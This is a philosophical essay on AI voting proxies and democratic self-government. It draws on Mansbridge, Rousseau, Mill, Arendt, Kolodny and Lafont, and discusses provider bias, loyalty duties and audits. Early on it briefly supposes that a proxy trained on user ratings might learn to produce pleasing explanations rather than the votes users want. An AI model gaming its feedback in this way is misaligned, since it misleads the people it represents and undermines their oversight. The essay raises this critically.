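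Mansbridge's *Rethinking Representation* (2003) distinguishes four kinds of representative. Voters hold "promissory" representatives to their campaign promises, while "anticipatory" ones do what they expect voters to approve of at the next election. "Gyroscopic" representatives follow their own principles and judgment, and "surrogate" ones act for people outside their districts. A proxy bound by its profile resembles the promissory kind, although a profile with only one sentence about taxes commits it to very little. If a provider trained its model on users' ratings, the proxy would resemble the anticipatory kind, but it might learn to write explanations users like rather than cast the votes they would want, because that can be easier.

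The best defence of proxies draws on the idea of the gyroscopic representative, who relies largely on their own judgment and responds little to sanctions. Mansbridge (2011), in *Clarifying the Concept of Representation*, proposes replacing the idea of the trustee with a "selection model", in which voters select, and sometimes replace, representatives of this kind. According to Scholars Strategy Network's summary of the theory, *Jane J. Mansbridge*, many voters look for someone like themselves with consistent motives, and only occasionally remove that person. If a legislator can be good without responding much to sanctions, the same trait is hardly an objection to a proxy.

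Citizens need some basis for choosing a proxy, however. Voters know a candidate from a career, a party and years of public remarks, and the candidate will probably be much the same person after the election. A citizen choosing a proxy mostly sees a brand name and an interview. Training produces the proxy's equivalent of a candidate's motives, and the provider can replace the model next month under the same name. A proxy that votes well only because someone trained it to is like Pettit's virtuous ruler, except that another party can deliberately change its virtue.

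The selection model also relies on a softer kind of accountability, in which representatives explain themselves. But in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, Mansbridge adds that representatives' motives are always mixed, so even a trusted legislator acts with some thought of the next election. An AI proxy has no election to consider, so citizens can hold it accountable only through its explanations.

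### Answering for a vote

Revel and Pénigaud criticize systems that work out the collective will and make it binding. They compare such a system to Multivac, the supercomputer in Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, which interviews a single citizen and then decides who should govern. They welcome AI that helps a public find out what it thinks, but they object to letting the AI's findings replace a vote.

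Defenders of this view argue in part that voting makes equality visible. Each voter decides for herself how to express her preference as a mark on a ballot, and each mark counts the same. Everybody can understand the rule and knows that everybody else can. A language model turns sentences into a result by steps nobody can follow, so people who agree to abide by the result don't know what they are agreeing to.

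This objection is strong against Multivac but weaker against personal proxies. If a million proxies cast a million ballots, anyone can still count them. The step that is hard to inspect comes earlier, when the model turns a profile into a yes or a no. One citizen may have a long profile and an excellent model, while her neighbour has a cheap model and a profile containing one remark about taxes. Their votes count equally, but their proxies may not have represented them equally well.

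Revel and Pénigaud also apply Pettit's requirement of equally shared control. They argue that nobody can verify before the decision that the model treated all contributions equally, and that nobody can hold it to account afterwards, because it bears no moral responsibility for its output. To be answerable, an agent needs a coherent character, so that others know what to expect of it. According to the theory of group agents that Pettit developed with Christian List, corporations, churches and unions can have such a character. But a language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything, including the opposite of what it did. Revel and Pénigaud concede that people make up reasons too, but officials are liable for what they do, and the principles they apply are supposed to mean something to them.

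The complaint about coherence concerns the models of 2025 and may weaken as models become more consistent, especially if they work from a written profile. The point about liability will still hold, because better reasoning doesn't give a proxy anything to lose. Accountability may not require a conscience, though. A water company has no conscience, but people can hold it to account because it has money that a court can take, directors whom shareholders can dismiss, and public commitments that critics can quote back to it. Of these, a proxy could have only public commitments.

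A citizen can check an AI proxy's vote in a way that nobody can check a senator's. Nobody can rerun a senator's vote to find out whether a donation changed it, but the citizen can run her proxy's vote again with a line added to the profile about a small child and an old house. If the no becomes a yes, she has learned something about what the vote depended on, probably more than she would from any explanation the model writes. The provider would have to keep the exact version of the model that voted, and she might need several runs, because a model can give different answers to the same question. The test helps her decide whether to trust the proxy next time, but it doesn't hold anyone responsible for the vote already cast. If accountability means more than correction, it has to fall on the provider.

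Revel and Pénigaud's last argument is that authorization in a democracy is conditional, and would stop being so if people believed they were dealing with a superintelligent system, because no one would feel qualified to resist its judgment. A proxy advertised as knowing its principal better than she knows herself could have the same effect on a smaller scale, because she would still be able to correct it but would see no reason to.

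### Dismissal

Defenders of proxies can reply that a citizen can dismiss her proxy immediately, which no voter can do to a legislator. This answers much of Revel and Pénigaud's criticism, which is about systems that decide for everyone and that no individual could dismiss. It also appears to answer Pettit, since the proxy stays in place only as long as the citizen wishes.

A citizen who keeps control of her proxy still has to notice when something is wrong. Sajjanhar (2026), in *AI Agents and the Next Layer of India's Digital Infrastructure*, asks how anyone will identify and contest errors once agents act continuously and automatically. She observes that when AI only assists, the user still authorizes the final action, so it is clear who is accountable. A proxy acts without that authorization, so it may already have acted on an error before anyone notices.

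Suppose a proxy votes on 300 measures a year on a citizen's behalf and misrepresents her on 15 of them. If it sends her a message about one randomly chosen vote each week, she will see 52 votes and, on average, between two and three of the 15 mistakes. Habermolt's weekly email about the most likely misrepresentation should reveal more mistakes, unless the model that selects it makes the same errors about her as the proxy.

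She also has to recognize the mistake. She might get a message that the proxy voted against higher water charges because she opposes new taxes. The reason is accurate but incomplete, and she would probably accept it and delete the message. To object, she would have to know that the increase was meant to pay for removing lead, which is the kind of thing she got a proxy to avoid looking up. How often users correct their proxies is a factual question, but the design makes it easy not to.

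A proxy may also be hard to dismiss. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect people to find it harder to leave a general-purpose AI agent than an ordinary website, because the agent will have learned about them over years and a new one would have to start again. A citizen might therefore reasonably keep her proxy after one bad vote. Many voters forgive a legislator for the same reason, though they can judge his rival by the rival's own record.

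Control requires vigilance, and Pettit repeats the republican saying that the price of liberty is eternal vigilance. Few people can keep that up alone, which is why proxies appeal to them. Citizens would have to share the work of watching their proxies, as they do with legislators. Consumer groups or an electoral commission could test every provider's model on the same invented profiles and bills and publish the results. This would catch errors that no citizen could see alone.

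### Two masters

Most of the errors that matter in this way would come from the provider. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish a representative, who acts for one party as a lawyer should, from a go-between, who moves between several parties as a matchmaker does. They also ask whose interests the intermediary advances and how far it determines what can happen between the parties. They argue that online platforms are go-betweens that serve themselves and set the terms for everyone else, and that unless something changes, the first successful AI agents will probably work the same way, because the large companies already have the users, the data and billions in investment to recover.

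They are writing mainly about shopping, search and work. They describe how recommendation systems nudge behaviour slightly, with effects that are usually harmless to any one person but add up over a huge population. The problem is worse for voting in one respect. An advertiser gains some extra sales from such nudges, but a vote has a threshold, so a small shift can reverse the result. Suppose a provider runs the proxies of 400,000 of a state's million voters and also operates water-intensive data centres there. After an update, 1 percent of those proxies switch from yes to no on the water charge. That moves 4,000 votes and changes the margin by 8,000, enough to defeat the bill in a close contest. Each principal had only a one in a hundred chance of being affected, so she could study her own proxy for a month and find nothing.

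A company can limit what citizens do through their proxies without intending to. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the techniques companies use to align models with rules of conduct can also limit what users can do. If a provider trained its models to stay out of partisan fights, for example, a citizen with strong partisan views might have a proxy that argues for those views only weakly.

Unlike Pettit, the philosopher Niko Kolodny describes the danger as some people standing below others. According to Bistagnino's *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence* (2025), Kolodny holds that representative democracy can avoid such inferiority if citizens keep sufficient control over decisions. On this view, a proxy does not by itself put anyone beneath anyone else, because software isn't a person. But the executives who can change how 400,000 people vote are people, and their fellow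 citizens have no comparable power over them. Bistagnino doubts that Kolodny's model captures the continuing relation between representatives and the people they represent. That doubt also applies to proxies, since a principal may come to hold views that her proxy first suggested to her.

### Loyalty by law, by design and by public ownership

Trustees and lawyers already owe a legal duty of loyalty to the people they act for, which broadly means not profiting from the position and not acting where interests conflict without the client's informed consent. Legislators could impose a similar duty on any company whose model votes in a citizen's name. A company with data centres, for example, would then have to tell users that it had a stake in a bill on water use, or abstain from voting on it for them.

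Such a duty would at least give the citizen someone to sue, but it fits proxies badly in two ways. A law firm normally can't represent both sides of a dispute, while a large provider would represent both sides of every vote, so the rule on conflicts, applied strictly, would forbid the business. A trustee also owes loyalty to the beneficiary's interests, which may differ from her wishes. A company with a duty to serve its users' interests could defend voting yes on the pipes even though its user had plainly told it not to. A duty suited to voting would have to put the user's instructions first.

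Kapoor and colleagues would rather change who controls the agent. They call for "agent advocates", which would act only for their users and could run on a person's own device or on an encrypted private cloud, out of the platform's reach. To make such agents possible, they propose broad public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms don't own, open standards for safety and for agents working together, and market rules that stop platforms shutting out competitors. A proxy running on a citizen's own machine would change only when she changed it, so a platform could not update it overnight. Whoever trained the model would still influence it, and if 400,000 people downloaded the same model, their proxies would all start with the same bias.

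A public agency could also supply the proxies. In India, a proposal called Doot would give every citizen a personal AI agent that runs on the country's digital public infrastructure, which includes a biometric identity system and a payments network. Its promoters present it as a way to decentralize AI and intend it for everyday tasks, such as arranging a pilgrim's travel. Sajjanhar objects that equal access to a proxy does not give people equal access to the conditions that shape what it does. The designers still choose the objectives and data standards, and a citizen may gain convenience without gaining any power over the system that interprets her.

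The objection grows stronger if the agents vote, because citizens need influence that doesn't depend on the government's goodwill, and here the government would supply the means of influencing it. Public ownership might still be defensible if the agents were run independently of ministers. Pettit favours independent bodies, subject to outside review, for decisions where electoral incentives are perverse, such as drawing district boundaries. Choosing a model to stand in for voters is another such decision. An independent commission could run one public proxy alongside private ones, which would also make bias in any of them easier to detect.

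### Control over the vote on the pipes

To keep control of her vote on the water charge, the citizen would need at least the following.

- **Notice:** She hears of the bill while she can still act. The message tells her how the proxy means to vote, that it is relying on one remark about taxes, and that the money would replace lead pipes.
- **The last word:** Her own vote replaces the proxy's until voting closes. If the proxy must vote tonight and she hasn't answered, it abstains, since she has never discussed the subject with it. She may lose a vote she would have liked to cast.
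- **A way to test it:** The provider keeps the version of the model that voted, so that she or someone acting for her can change the profile and run the vote again.
- **A way out:** She can move her profile to another provider, or vote without a proxy, and not lose her say on other bills by doing so.
- **Someone who answers:** The provider is liable for disloyalty and must disclose its own stake in water prices. Outside auditors check whether proxies on its model lean against the bill.
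- **A share in the rules:** Together with other citizens, she can contest the wording of the bill, the method of counting, and the decision to let proxies vote at all.

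## The view that citizens must take part in person

Suppose a citizen has full control over her proxy, its provider is honest and can't tamper with it, and it always casts the vote she would have cast if she had studied the bill and voted herself. She would never have a reason to overrule it. Some people would still deny that she governs herself, because she takes no part in the decisions.

Those who think citizens must take part in person have different reasons. Some follow Rousseau in thinking that nobody can will anything on someone else's behalf. Others care about what politics teaches participants, whether laws are the citizens' own work, or whether citizens stand as equals. People often confuse these reasons, and imagining a perfectly accurate proxy helps to separate them. No real proxy is that accurate, but an objection that would apply even to a perfect one doesn't depend on proxies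 making mistakes.

### Rousseau and the will

In the chapter *Deputies or Representatives* of *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argues that a people can let others carry out its laws but can't let others make them. He reasons that making law is an act of will, and that another person's will is either the same as mine or different, so no one can represent it. Deputies are therefore only stewards, and a law that the people has not ratified in person is not a law. He thought the English were free only while they were electing members of Parliament, and were slaves once the election was over.

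Rousseau gives the reason in an earlier chapter, *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*. A people can say that it now wants what a certain man wants, but it can't promise to want whatever he will want tomorrow, because a will can't bind itself for the future. Even if their wills always agreed, Rousseau adds, it would be by luck, with no guarantee.

Much of this argument does not apply to a perfect proxy. A people that promises to obey a ruler has to follow his will even when it changes, whereas the proxy follows the citizen's will. If she changes her mind about water charges, its vote changes too. The agreement isn't luck either, because engineers built the proxy to agree with her. Rousseau assumed that a representative has interests of his own, which sooner or later conflict with those of the people he acts for, and did not consider a proxy that reliably copies the citizen's will.

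Rousseau would have a second objection. He thinks the *general will* should rule, and that it aims at the common good and is not the sum of what each person wants for herself. An assembly voting on a law should therefore ask whether the law fits the general will, not whether each member likes it. A proxy working from the remark "opposes new taxes" would be reporting a citizen's preference when the question was what the whole community should do about lead. But this is a fault in the interview. The proxy could ask her what she thinks the community needs, and a perfect proxy would give her answer to whichever question was on the ballot.

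Rousseau's standard would let proxies act as stewards and draft the bill on the pipes, but the citizens would have to ratify it in person, which no proxy can do for them.

No large state meets this standard either. Rousseau accepted this and thought a people could keep its sovereignty only if its city was very small. He also noted that the Greeks could spend their days in the public square because slaves did their work. He asked whether liberty can survive only with the help of slavery, and answered, "It may be so."

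Rousseau relaxed the requirement of taking part in person when he gave practical advice. In the *Considerations on the Government of Poland* (1772), he granted that a large state can legislate only through delegates. To keep them honest, he proposed that voters replace them often and bind them to exact instructions. Each local assembly would debate and approve the instructions, keep a signed copy, and examine its deputy when he returned. It could punish a disobedient deputy by barring him from standing again or, if necessary, beheading him.

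An accurate proxy comes close to being the deputy Rousseau wanted. He thought that a whole people is impossible to corrupt but easy to deceive, while its deputies are hard to deceive but easy to corrupt. A proxy that has read the bill and cannot gain from a bribe would do better than either, as long as nobody bribes its provider. Rousseau also thought voters would not blame a deputy for giving his own opinion on a matter they had not foreseen, provided he did nothing against their express will.

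But the Polish deputy's instructions came from a meeting, while a proxy's come from a private interview. Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI*, lists this kind of individualization among the ways AI erodes the general will. He would renew the social contract by having the public take part in choices about AI. This suggests a more modest use for Rousseau's standard. A country can't ask all its citizens to ratify 300 measures a year, but it can ask them to ratify a few. The decision to let proxies vote at all should probably be one of them, since proxies could hardly authorize themselves.

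### What politics teaches

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that even a perfect despot would harm his subjects. He granted, for the sake of argument, that the despot knows everything and makes only good laws. One man of superhuman energy would still be managing the affairs of "a mentally passive people". Few people think hard about something they can't affect, so the subjects would lose first their knowledge of public affairs and then their interest in them.

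Mill thought that taking part in public life educates citizens. Someone who sits on a jury or holds a parish office has to weigh interests other than his own and apply rules meant for the common good, usually alongside people with more practice at it. Mill thought this mattered most for people whose work was routine and gave them little else to think about.

In *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), the political theorist Carole Pateman built on Mill and Rousseau to answer political scientists who thought that a stable democracy needs only limited participation from ordinary people. She argued that people learn to take part by taking part, above all at work, where they spend most of their days. She drew on studies linking a say in the workplace to *political efficacy*, the sense that one can make a difference in politics. She also distinguished full participation, in which every member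 has equal power over the outcome, from pseudo-participation, in which managers let workers discuss a decision the managers have already made. A citizen who has instructed her AI proxy has more than pseudo-participation, but if she only reads its reasons the next morning and clicks to approve, she has little more.

A perfect proxy does not answer this argument and may make things worse, because a proxy that made mistakes would at least give the citizen a reason to look at the bill. The Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* applies the argument to augmented democracy. It distinguishes between politics that turns people's preferences into decisions and politics that forms citizens, and it argues that personal AI representatives do only the first. Its model of politics that forms citizens is ancient Athens, where the Assembly met about forty times a year and most male citizens spent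 a year on the Council of Five Hundred, which set the agenda. A few administrators could have made the decisions much faster.

The subjects of Mill's despot have no reason to think about politics, because their thinking has no effect. A citizen whose proxy copies her current views still has the incentive that Mill wanted people to have, because reading about an issue may change her mind and therefore the proxy's vote. But if the proxy predicts what she would conclude after reading, her reading changes nothing, because the proxy has already allowed for her conclusion. So the better a proxy represents her considered judgment, the closer she comes to the position of the despot's subjects.

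It also becomes less clear what the proxy is predicting. *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a critique of Schneier and Sanders on Schneier's website, argues that people form preferences in the process of governing, so a government can't simply count them. A citizen who has left politics to her proxy for twenty years may have few political views beyond those she gave in her first interview. The proxy could go on predicting what she would think if she took an interest, but it would have less and less of her own thinking to go on.

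Defenders of proxies can fairly answer that most citizens of representative states take little part now. For many, a proxy would replace an occasional trip to the polling station, which probably teaches them very little. The Cosmos Institute itself concedes that few people today would say their institutions sharpen their capacity for self-government. Mill concluded that the best government for any community larger than a small town must be representative, because its people can take part personally in only minor portions of public business. Political education also doesn't guarantee good decisions. The Athenian Assembly once voted to kill all the men of Mytilene and enslave the women and children, although it reversed the decision the next day.

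The educational argument doesn't require citizens to learn by voting on bills. A country could leave most bills to proxies, and citizens could spend the time this saved on juries, school boards and parish councils. Mill thought that even the smallest public function was useful, and Pateman was more concerned with participation in factories than in parliaments.

Andrew Sorota, head of research at the Office of Eric Schmidt, doubts that people can confine the habit of deferring in this way. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, he warns that people who are used to letting machines make ordinary decisions will struggle to take back control when the stakes are high. He compares them with Soviet citizens who, in his account, had lost the practice of democratic argument by the time Mikhail Gorbachev invited them to take part. The comparison is loose because Soviet citizens, unlike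 citizens with proxies, had good reason to fear speaking up. Still, it is plausible that people lose the ability to govern themselves when they stop practicing it. This matters if citizens must keep control of their proxies, because a person who never looks at a bill can't tell whether her proxy still represents her views accurately.

So the argument shows that the citizen must take part in something often enough to remain a competent judge of what her proxy does, but not that she must vote on the pipes herself. Schneier and Sanders's essay for AI Frontiers similarly makes the promise of proxies depend on people not letting AI erode their "democratic instincts". How often is enough is a factual question, and neither Mill nor the Cosmos Institute gives a number.

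### Laws of one's own making

Some philosophers would object to a citizen's proxy even if she were a retired politician with nothing left to learn about self-government. On their view, as Lechterman describes it, a system's policies would not come from the people's own agency, even if it tracked their preferences and the demands of justice better than democracy does. People could reasonably feel alienated from the world it made, because having a voice is valuable partly for letting them see their society as something they have made.

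The fullest defence of this idea comes from Lovett and Zuehl (2022), in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*. They imagine that a reliable deity creates an algorithm that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. They admit that in a society as unjust as ours, there would be strong reasons to replace the legislature with it, but they still think something would be lost. Because everyone is equally powerless under the algorithm, they conclude that the loss is one of autonomy rather than equality. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they understand autonomy as being the author of one's own life. They find the same loss when an old constitution constrains living people, even though the people who wrote it are dead and don't rank above anyone.

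Authorship in this sense requires more than people getting what they want. If a lottery assigns someone the job she would have chosen, she still has not chosen it. People's intentions have to help bring about the result, and in the right way. Lovett and Zuehl suggest that if a third party keeps arranging the world so that people's intentions come true, those people may not count as expressing their intentions.

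Kolodny and others object that no citizen is the author of a law, because no citizen controls what the law will be. Lovett and Zuehl reply that citizens can be authors jointly, just as the members of a jazz quartet together create music that none of them controls. Joint authorship requires a kind of joint intention, which people have when they meet three conditions.

- Each of them aims at the group's doing the thing.
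- Each has a plan for contributing to it, and the plans fit together.
- Most would carry out their part only if they thought enough others would do theirs.

A vote can be a contribution in this sense even if the result would have been the same without it.

A proxy's vote easily meets part of this standard, because the citizen's answers shaped the profile, the profile shaped the vote, and the vote helped to pass the bill. Lovett and Zuehl also hold that people govern themselves when they act through representatives, so they can't require her to vote on everything herself. A defender of proxies could say that the proxy only transmits her will, as the post does when she mails a ballot, though less directly.

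If a citizen has never thought about lead pipes, she has no will about them for her AI proxy to carry out. Even a perfect proxy votes on the intention she would have formed. Suppose a matchmaker could always predict whom you would marry, and registered the marriage while you were asleep. You would have said yes, but you still didn't choose your spouse. Most people care far less about choosing their water charges, so the loss there is much smaller, but more accurate predictions would not remove it in either case.

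This objection doesn't apply when a proxy carries out an explicit instruction, because the vote then expresses an intention the citizen has. When the proxy predicts her view on a new question, the vote expresses only her general intention to leave such questions to it. She and her fellow citizens might then be joint authors of the arrangement under which proxies make their laws, but not of the law on the pipes.

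The reply that people already take little part has some force here too. Lovett and Zuehl accept that politically apathetic people miss out on the good of authorship. Lovett (2020), in *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*, adds that even people who vote may get little of it, because they are too ignorant to know what their choices will lead to, and too irrational and easily led for those choices to be independent. A tired citizen who votes no because she stopped reading at "raise water charges" is hardly the author of whatever follows. But this shows only that her own vote may be no more an act of authorship than the proxy's. If software explained the bill and left the vote to her, she would understand it better and still make the choice herself, though it would take her an evening.

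How much authorship is worth remains an open question. Lechterman thinks many people might give it up for a dramatic reduction in injustice. He cites a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51 percent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 40 percent in the United States, 31 percent in Britain and above 75 percent in China. But these respondents supported replacing politicians, not giving up their own votes, so the figures may reflect how people see politicians more than how much they value making laws themselves.

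### Appearing before others

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt valued taking part for another reason. In *The Human Condition* (1958) she distinguished labour, which keeps people alive, and work, which makes lasting things, from *action*, which is what people do and say in front of one another. Through action a person begins something new and shows others who she is. This differs from the authorship argument because Arendt thought that action almost never achieves its purpose, since too many other people's intentions get in the way. A citizen who speaks against the water charge and loses has still acted in Arendt's sense.

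On Arendt's account, even a perfect proxy can't act for a citizen, because it predicts what she would do from what she has done and said, and action can't be predicted. Other people would also meet the proxy instead of her. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, the proxies argued under aliases so that status and gender would not count, which is fairer but doesn't show anyone who the citizens are. In *On Revolution* (1963), Arendt held that people can delegate the care of their interests but not their actions or opinions.

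Arendt's argument proves less about voting than it seems to. A secret ballot, like a vote cast by a proxy, doesn't show anyone who the voter is, and Arendt complained that a voting booth has room for only one person. A citizen who voted by phone without a proxy would not be acting in her sense either. Arendt also didn't think that everybody had to act. She hoped for a system of local councils run by the people who cared enough to come, and she counted freedom from politics as a liberty for everyone else.

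A remaining argument is that citizens who want to speak need other people to speak to. If everyone else sends a proxy to the town meeting, the one citizen who attends can speak only to software. The people who stayed home have deprived her of an audience, even if their proxies represent them perfectly well.

### Nobody above anybody else

Kolodny thinks democracy is valuable because it prevents some people from ranking above others. As Lovett and Zuehl summarize his view, unequal political power creates a hierarchy akin to hereditary caste. For Daniel Viehoff, equal power is part of a relationship among citizens that resembles friendship. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), he considers what to tell someone who asks why she should obey a law, and one answer is that all of us had an equal say in making it. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008)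 that people must be able to *see* that their society treats them as equals. Because people disagree about justice and their judgments lean towards their own interests, he thinks the way to show them equal treatment is to give them an equal say.

A perfect proxy does well by Kolodny's standard, which is equal opportunity for influence and doesn't require anyone to take part. As Lovett and Zuehl put it, nobody becomes my superior simply because they voted and I didn't. A citizen whose proxy votes while she sleeps has the same opportunity as her neighbour. She may even be better off than if everybody voted in person on everything, since, as Lechterman observes, direct democracy may favour people with more education, leisure and motivation.

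Much the same is true of a version of the argument that starts from autonomy. In *An Autonomy-Based Argument for Democracy* (2021), James Wilson argues that people who live under common institutions constantly shape one another's choices and responsibilities, so each has an equal claim to authority over the terms of those institutions. People can hold authority without using it every day, so a citizen who lends her vote to a proxy and can take it back seems to keep her share of it.

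The argument does rule out some uses of AI. Kolodny distinguishes *correspondence*, which a person has when a decision matches what she would choose, from *contributory influence*, which she has when her input counts towards the decision. Lafont's *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) also refers readers to this distinction. If a ministry used a model to estimate what everyone wanted and then enacted the result, citizens would have correspondence, perhaps perfect, but no influence. If a million proxies each cast a vote for a different citizen, the citizens would have some of both.

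Lechterman thinks AI may pose a deeper problem for the argument. He imagines an "algocrat", an artificial ruler that has read everything ever digitized and governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good. It considers people's preferences where it thinks them relevant but doesn't have to follow them. It is cleverer than any of its subjects, but it isn't a person, doesn't live among them, and gets none of the privileges of power, so obeying it makes nobody socially inferior to anyone. If democracy is valuable because it prevents some people from ranking above others, the algocrat might do that just as well. Lechterman concludes that either the case for democracy is weaker than many philosophers have thought or its supporters need to re-examine it.

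One reply is that any real algocrat would have owners, and Kolodny's argument would apply to them as it does to the executives of a proxy provider. This is a good reply, but it is an objection to the owners' power, not to citizens' absence. It would give citizens with secure control over their proxies no reason to vote in person.

Sorota argues that people want their society to recognize them as free and equal, an idea he takes from Francis Fukuyama, who took it from Hegel. He thinks an AI system can't give them this recognition because it can neither respect nor disrespect anyone. He cites the Dutch government's use of automated systems to monitor welfare benefits, which led to false accusations of fraud against more than 20,000 families. In his view, even perfect transparency would not solve the problem, because a decision that is explained to people is still imposed on them.

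This argument works better against the algocrat than against proxies. A citizen's proxy casts a vote that counts as much as anyone's, so her society recognizes her at least to that extent. But much of the recognition voters get comes from people who want their votes, such as candidates who knock on their doors and neighbours who try to persuade them. If proxies did the voting, campaigners would aim their arguments at the proxies, and she could have an equal vote without anyone having a reason to speak to her.

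Viehoff's comparison with friendship shows how much taking part in person might matter. Suppose three friends let perfectly accurate bots settle where they go on holiday, what they eat and how they split the bill. If they settled everything this way, they would still be equals, each with an equal say and none dominating the others, but it would be an odd friendship. Most citizens will never meet, so using proxies would do less damage to their relationship. The equal-standing argument therefore gives citizens strong reasons to insist on equal votes and equally good proxies, but only a weak reason to take part in person.

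### Choosing what to hand over

Autonomous people often hand over decisions. Someone who leaves her taxes to an accountant and the garden to her husband is still the author of her life, or "part author" of it, as Raz puts it, and she decides which decisions to keep. A citizen could do the same in politics, for example by voting in person on schools and housing, because she cares about them, and leaving the rest to her proxy.

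I think this is the best reply to the authorship argument. It also partly answers Mill, since voting carefully on a few subjects probably teaches citizens more than voting carelessly on all of them. It doesn't satisfy Rousseau, who thought a people loses its freedom as soon as it lets itself be represented.

The reply depends on her having a real choice. Lovett and Zuehl point out that a person who must either become an engineer or be shot is not much of an author of her career. If people without proxies lost nearly all their influence, a citizen who got one would face a milder version of that choice, and her decision to delegate would not express much about her.

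She also has to know what she is handing over. Christiano's *The Rule of the Many* (1996) proposes dividing the work so that citizens choose the aims of their society and leave the means to others. That division is hard to apply to the pipes. Whether to pay for them through a water charge looks like a question of means, but it involves weighing children's health against household budgets. A citizen who thought she had kept the big questions for herself might find that the proxy had settled this one, even though she would have wanted to vote on it if she had known about the lead.

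A very accurate proxy could help a citizen take part in person by predicting which decisions she would want to vote on herself and asking her to vote on those. Proposals for proxies that consult the people they represent usually have them do so when they cannot confidently predict a person's vote. That is the wrong test if taking part matters in itself, because a citizen might want to cast her own vote on going to war even if her proxy could predict it with certainty.

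## The view that self-government means reasoning together

On the last of the four views, people who live under common laws govern themselves by giving one another reasons for those laws, and voting is only the final step. A citizen who voted in person on every bill that mattered to her, but never heard what anyone else thought of those bills, would not be governing herself. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont defends a version of this view that does not require endless meetings or unanimous agreement.

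### Obeying a law of one's own accord

Lafont starts from the fact that laws force people to do things. Scientists can ignore someone who still believes a refuted theory, because they aren't forcing anything on him. A majority that passes a water charge makes everybody pay, including those who voted against it, who have as much right to make laws as the majority does. So besides finding the best policy, the majority must justify it to the people it will coerce, in a way that answers what they actually believe, however wrongheaded that seems. Only then can they come to obey the law of their own accord.

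Lafont gives the example of a mother who won't let her son text while driving. The mother is sure he is wrong, but she still owes him an answer to his objections. In a second case, she is just as sure when she forbids him a vegan diet, but his arguments gradually persuade her as she tries to answer them. Lafont thinks deliberation can help people with less power because anyone who has to answer an objection may find that she can't.

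No procedure could persuade everyone of every law, but Lafont thinks a citizen who can't accept a law should have somewhere to demand reasons for it and challenge them, such as a court that reviews legislation. Even if she loses there, she gets a reasoned judgment that she can criticize in public to reopen the debate, whereas after a secret ballot she learns only the vote count.

Lafont objects to arrangements that bypass the public's own reasoning and require *blind deference* to whatever decision results. She calls these anti-democratic shortcuts. She doesn't object to shortcuts in general, since there are far too many decisions for everyone to study them all. A voter who relies on a trustworthy source of information, for example, is only saving time.

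### Three ways of deferring blindly

After critics read the phrase in different ways, Lafont separated three meanings.

- **Politically blind:** The citizen has no reason to expect the decisions to match those she would have made herself, if she had thought about the matter with the relevant information. A voter who picks candidates by tossing a coin defers in this way.
- **Reflectively blind:** She has no reason of any kind for deferring to this person or body.
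- **Informationally blind:** She knows nothing about the subject.

Lafont is concerned specifically with political blindness. A citizen who knows nothing about pipes can follow a well-informed friend who shares her values and still keep some control over the result. But suppose she defers to a panel of engineers because they are more likely than she is to be right. She has a good reason for choosing them, but her deference is politically blind because she doesn't know whether they would weigh children's health against household budgets the way she would.

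Mansbridge holds that citizens who authorize an institution and can revoke the authorization aren't deferring blindly. Lafont replies that people who let a dictator make all their decisions would not be living in a democracy just because they could dismiss him later. If Lafont is right, citizens' power to close their AI proxies' accounts doesn't make the votes the proxies have already cast their own.

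The political theorist Robert Goodin challenged Lafont with two imaginary citizens who both accept majority rule. One has read a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives her what she wants more often than any other rule would. The other believes that majorities are the most likely to reach the correct answer. Lafont counts only the second citizen's deference as blind, because a correct decision might go against everything she values. The same distinction applies to AI proxies. A citizen isn't deferring blindly if she uses a proxy because she has reason to think it votes as she would, but she is if she uses it only because it has more information and reasons better than she does, even if it would cast the same votes.

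### Strangers chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear evidence on a question, discuss it and make a recommendation. Some theorists suggest that citizens with no opinion could follow the recommendation when they vote in a referendum. Lafont objects that unless the assembly is unanimous, someone who wasn't there has no more reason to think the majority shares her values than to think the minority does.

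This seems too strong. If the lot was fair and 60 of 100 members favoured the water charge, roughly 60 percent of the population would probably favour it after the same discussion. A citizen who knew of nothing unusual about her values could put her chance of agreeing at about 60 percent. If the vote was 95 to 5, she would have quite a good reason to follow the majority. But many people know that their values are unusual, and they can learn much less from the result.

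A personal proxy seems to offer something the assembly can't, which is a prediction about the individual citizen. It also appears to pass Lafont's test. Lafont says that deference isn't blind when a citizen thinks the agent will probably decide as she would, even if the citizen has no opinion on the issue and doesn't intend to form one. Lafont adds that a citizen may be wrong about how reliable a shortcut is without deferring blindly.

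The citizen still needs some reason to expect agreement, and that reason will be stronger on some subjects than on others. Years of tax votes that she checked and approved would give her a good reason to trust the proxy on taxes, but only a weak one to trust it on lead pipes. Lafont would call this "semi-blind", and she notes that voters are often in the same position when they elect someone they aren't very excited about. So an assembly and a proxy differ in degree. A proxy that agreed with her on unfamiliar subjects 70 percent of the time would be a better guide than the assembly that split 60 to 40, and a worse one than the assembly that split 95 to 5.

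Many people seem to judge assemblies in a similar way. In a survey by Pow, van Dijk and Marien that Lafont discusses, people were more willing to accept an assembly's decision when they saw its members as being like them, and they wanted enough members who resembled them on the trait relevant to the issue. A proxy built from someone's own interview should do well by that standard. But they also wanted members from the opposing camp. A citizen's own proxy wouldn't represent that camp, so her satisfaction might depend on whether other people's proxies did, and on whether anyone listened to them.

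### Predicting a view and owning it

Lafont makes another argument, which applies even if the prediction is accurate. To make a decision your own, she says, you have to fit it into everything else you believe, and "No one else can do this for you." People can support the same decision for incompatible reasons. One person might think editing the genes of human embryos is permissible because it is harmless, and another because the lives it could save outweigh the risks. These reasons commit them to different views on other questions.

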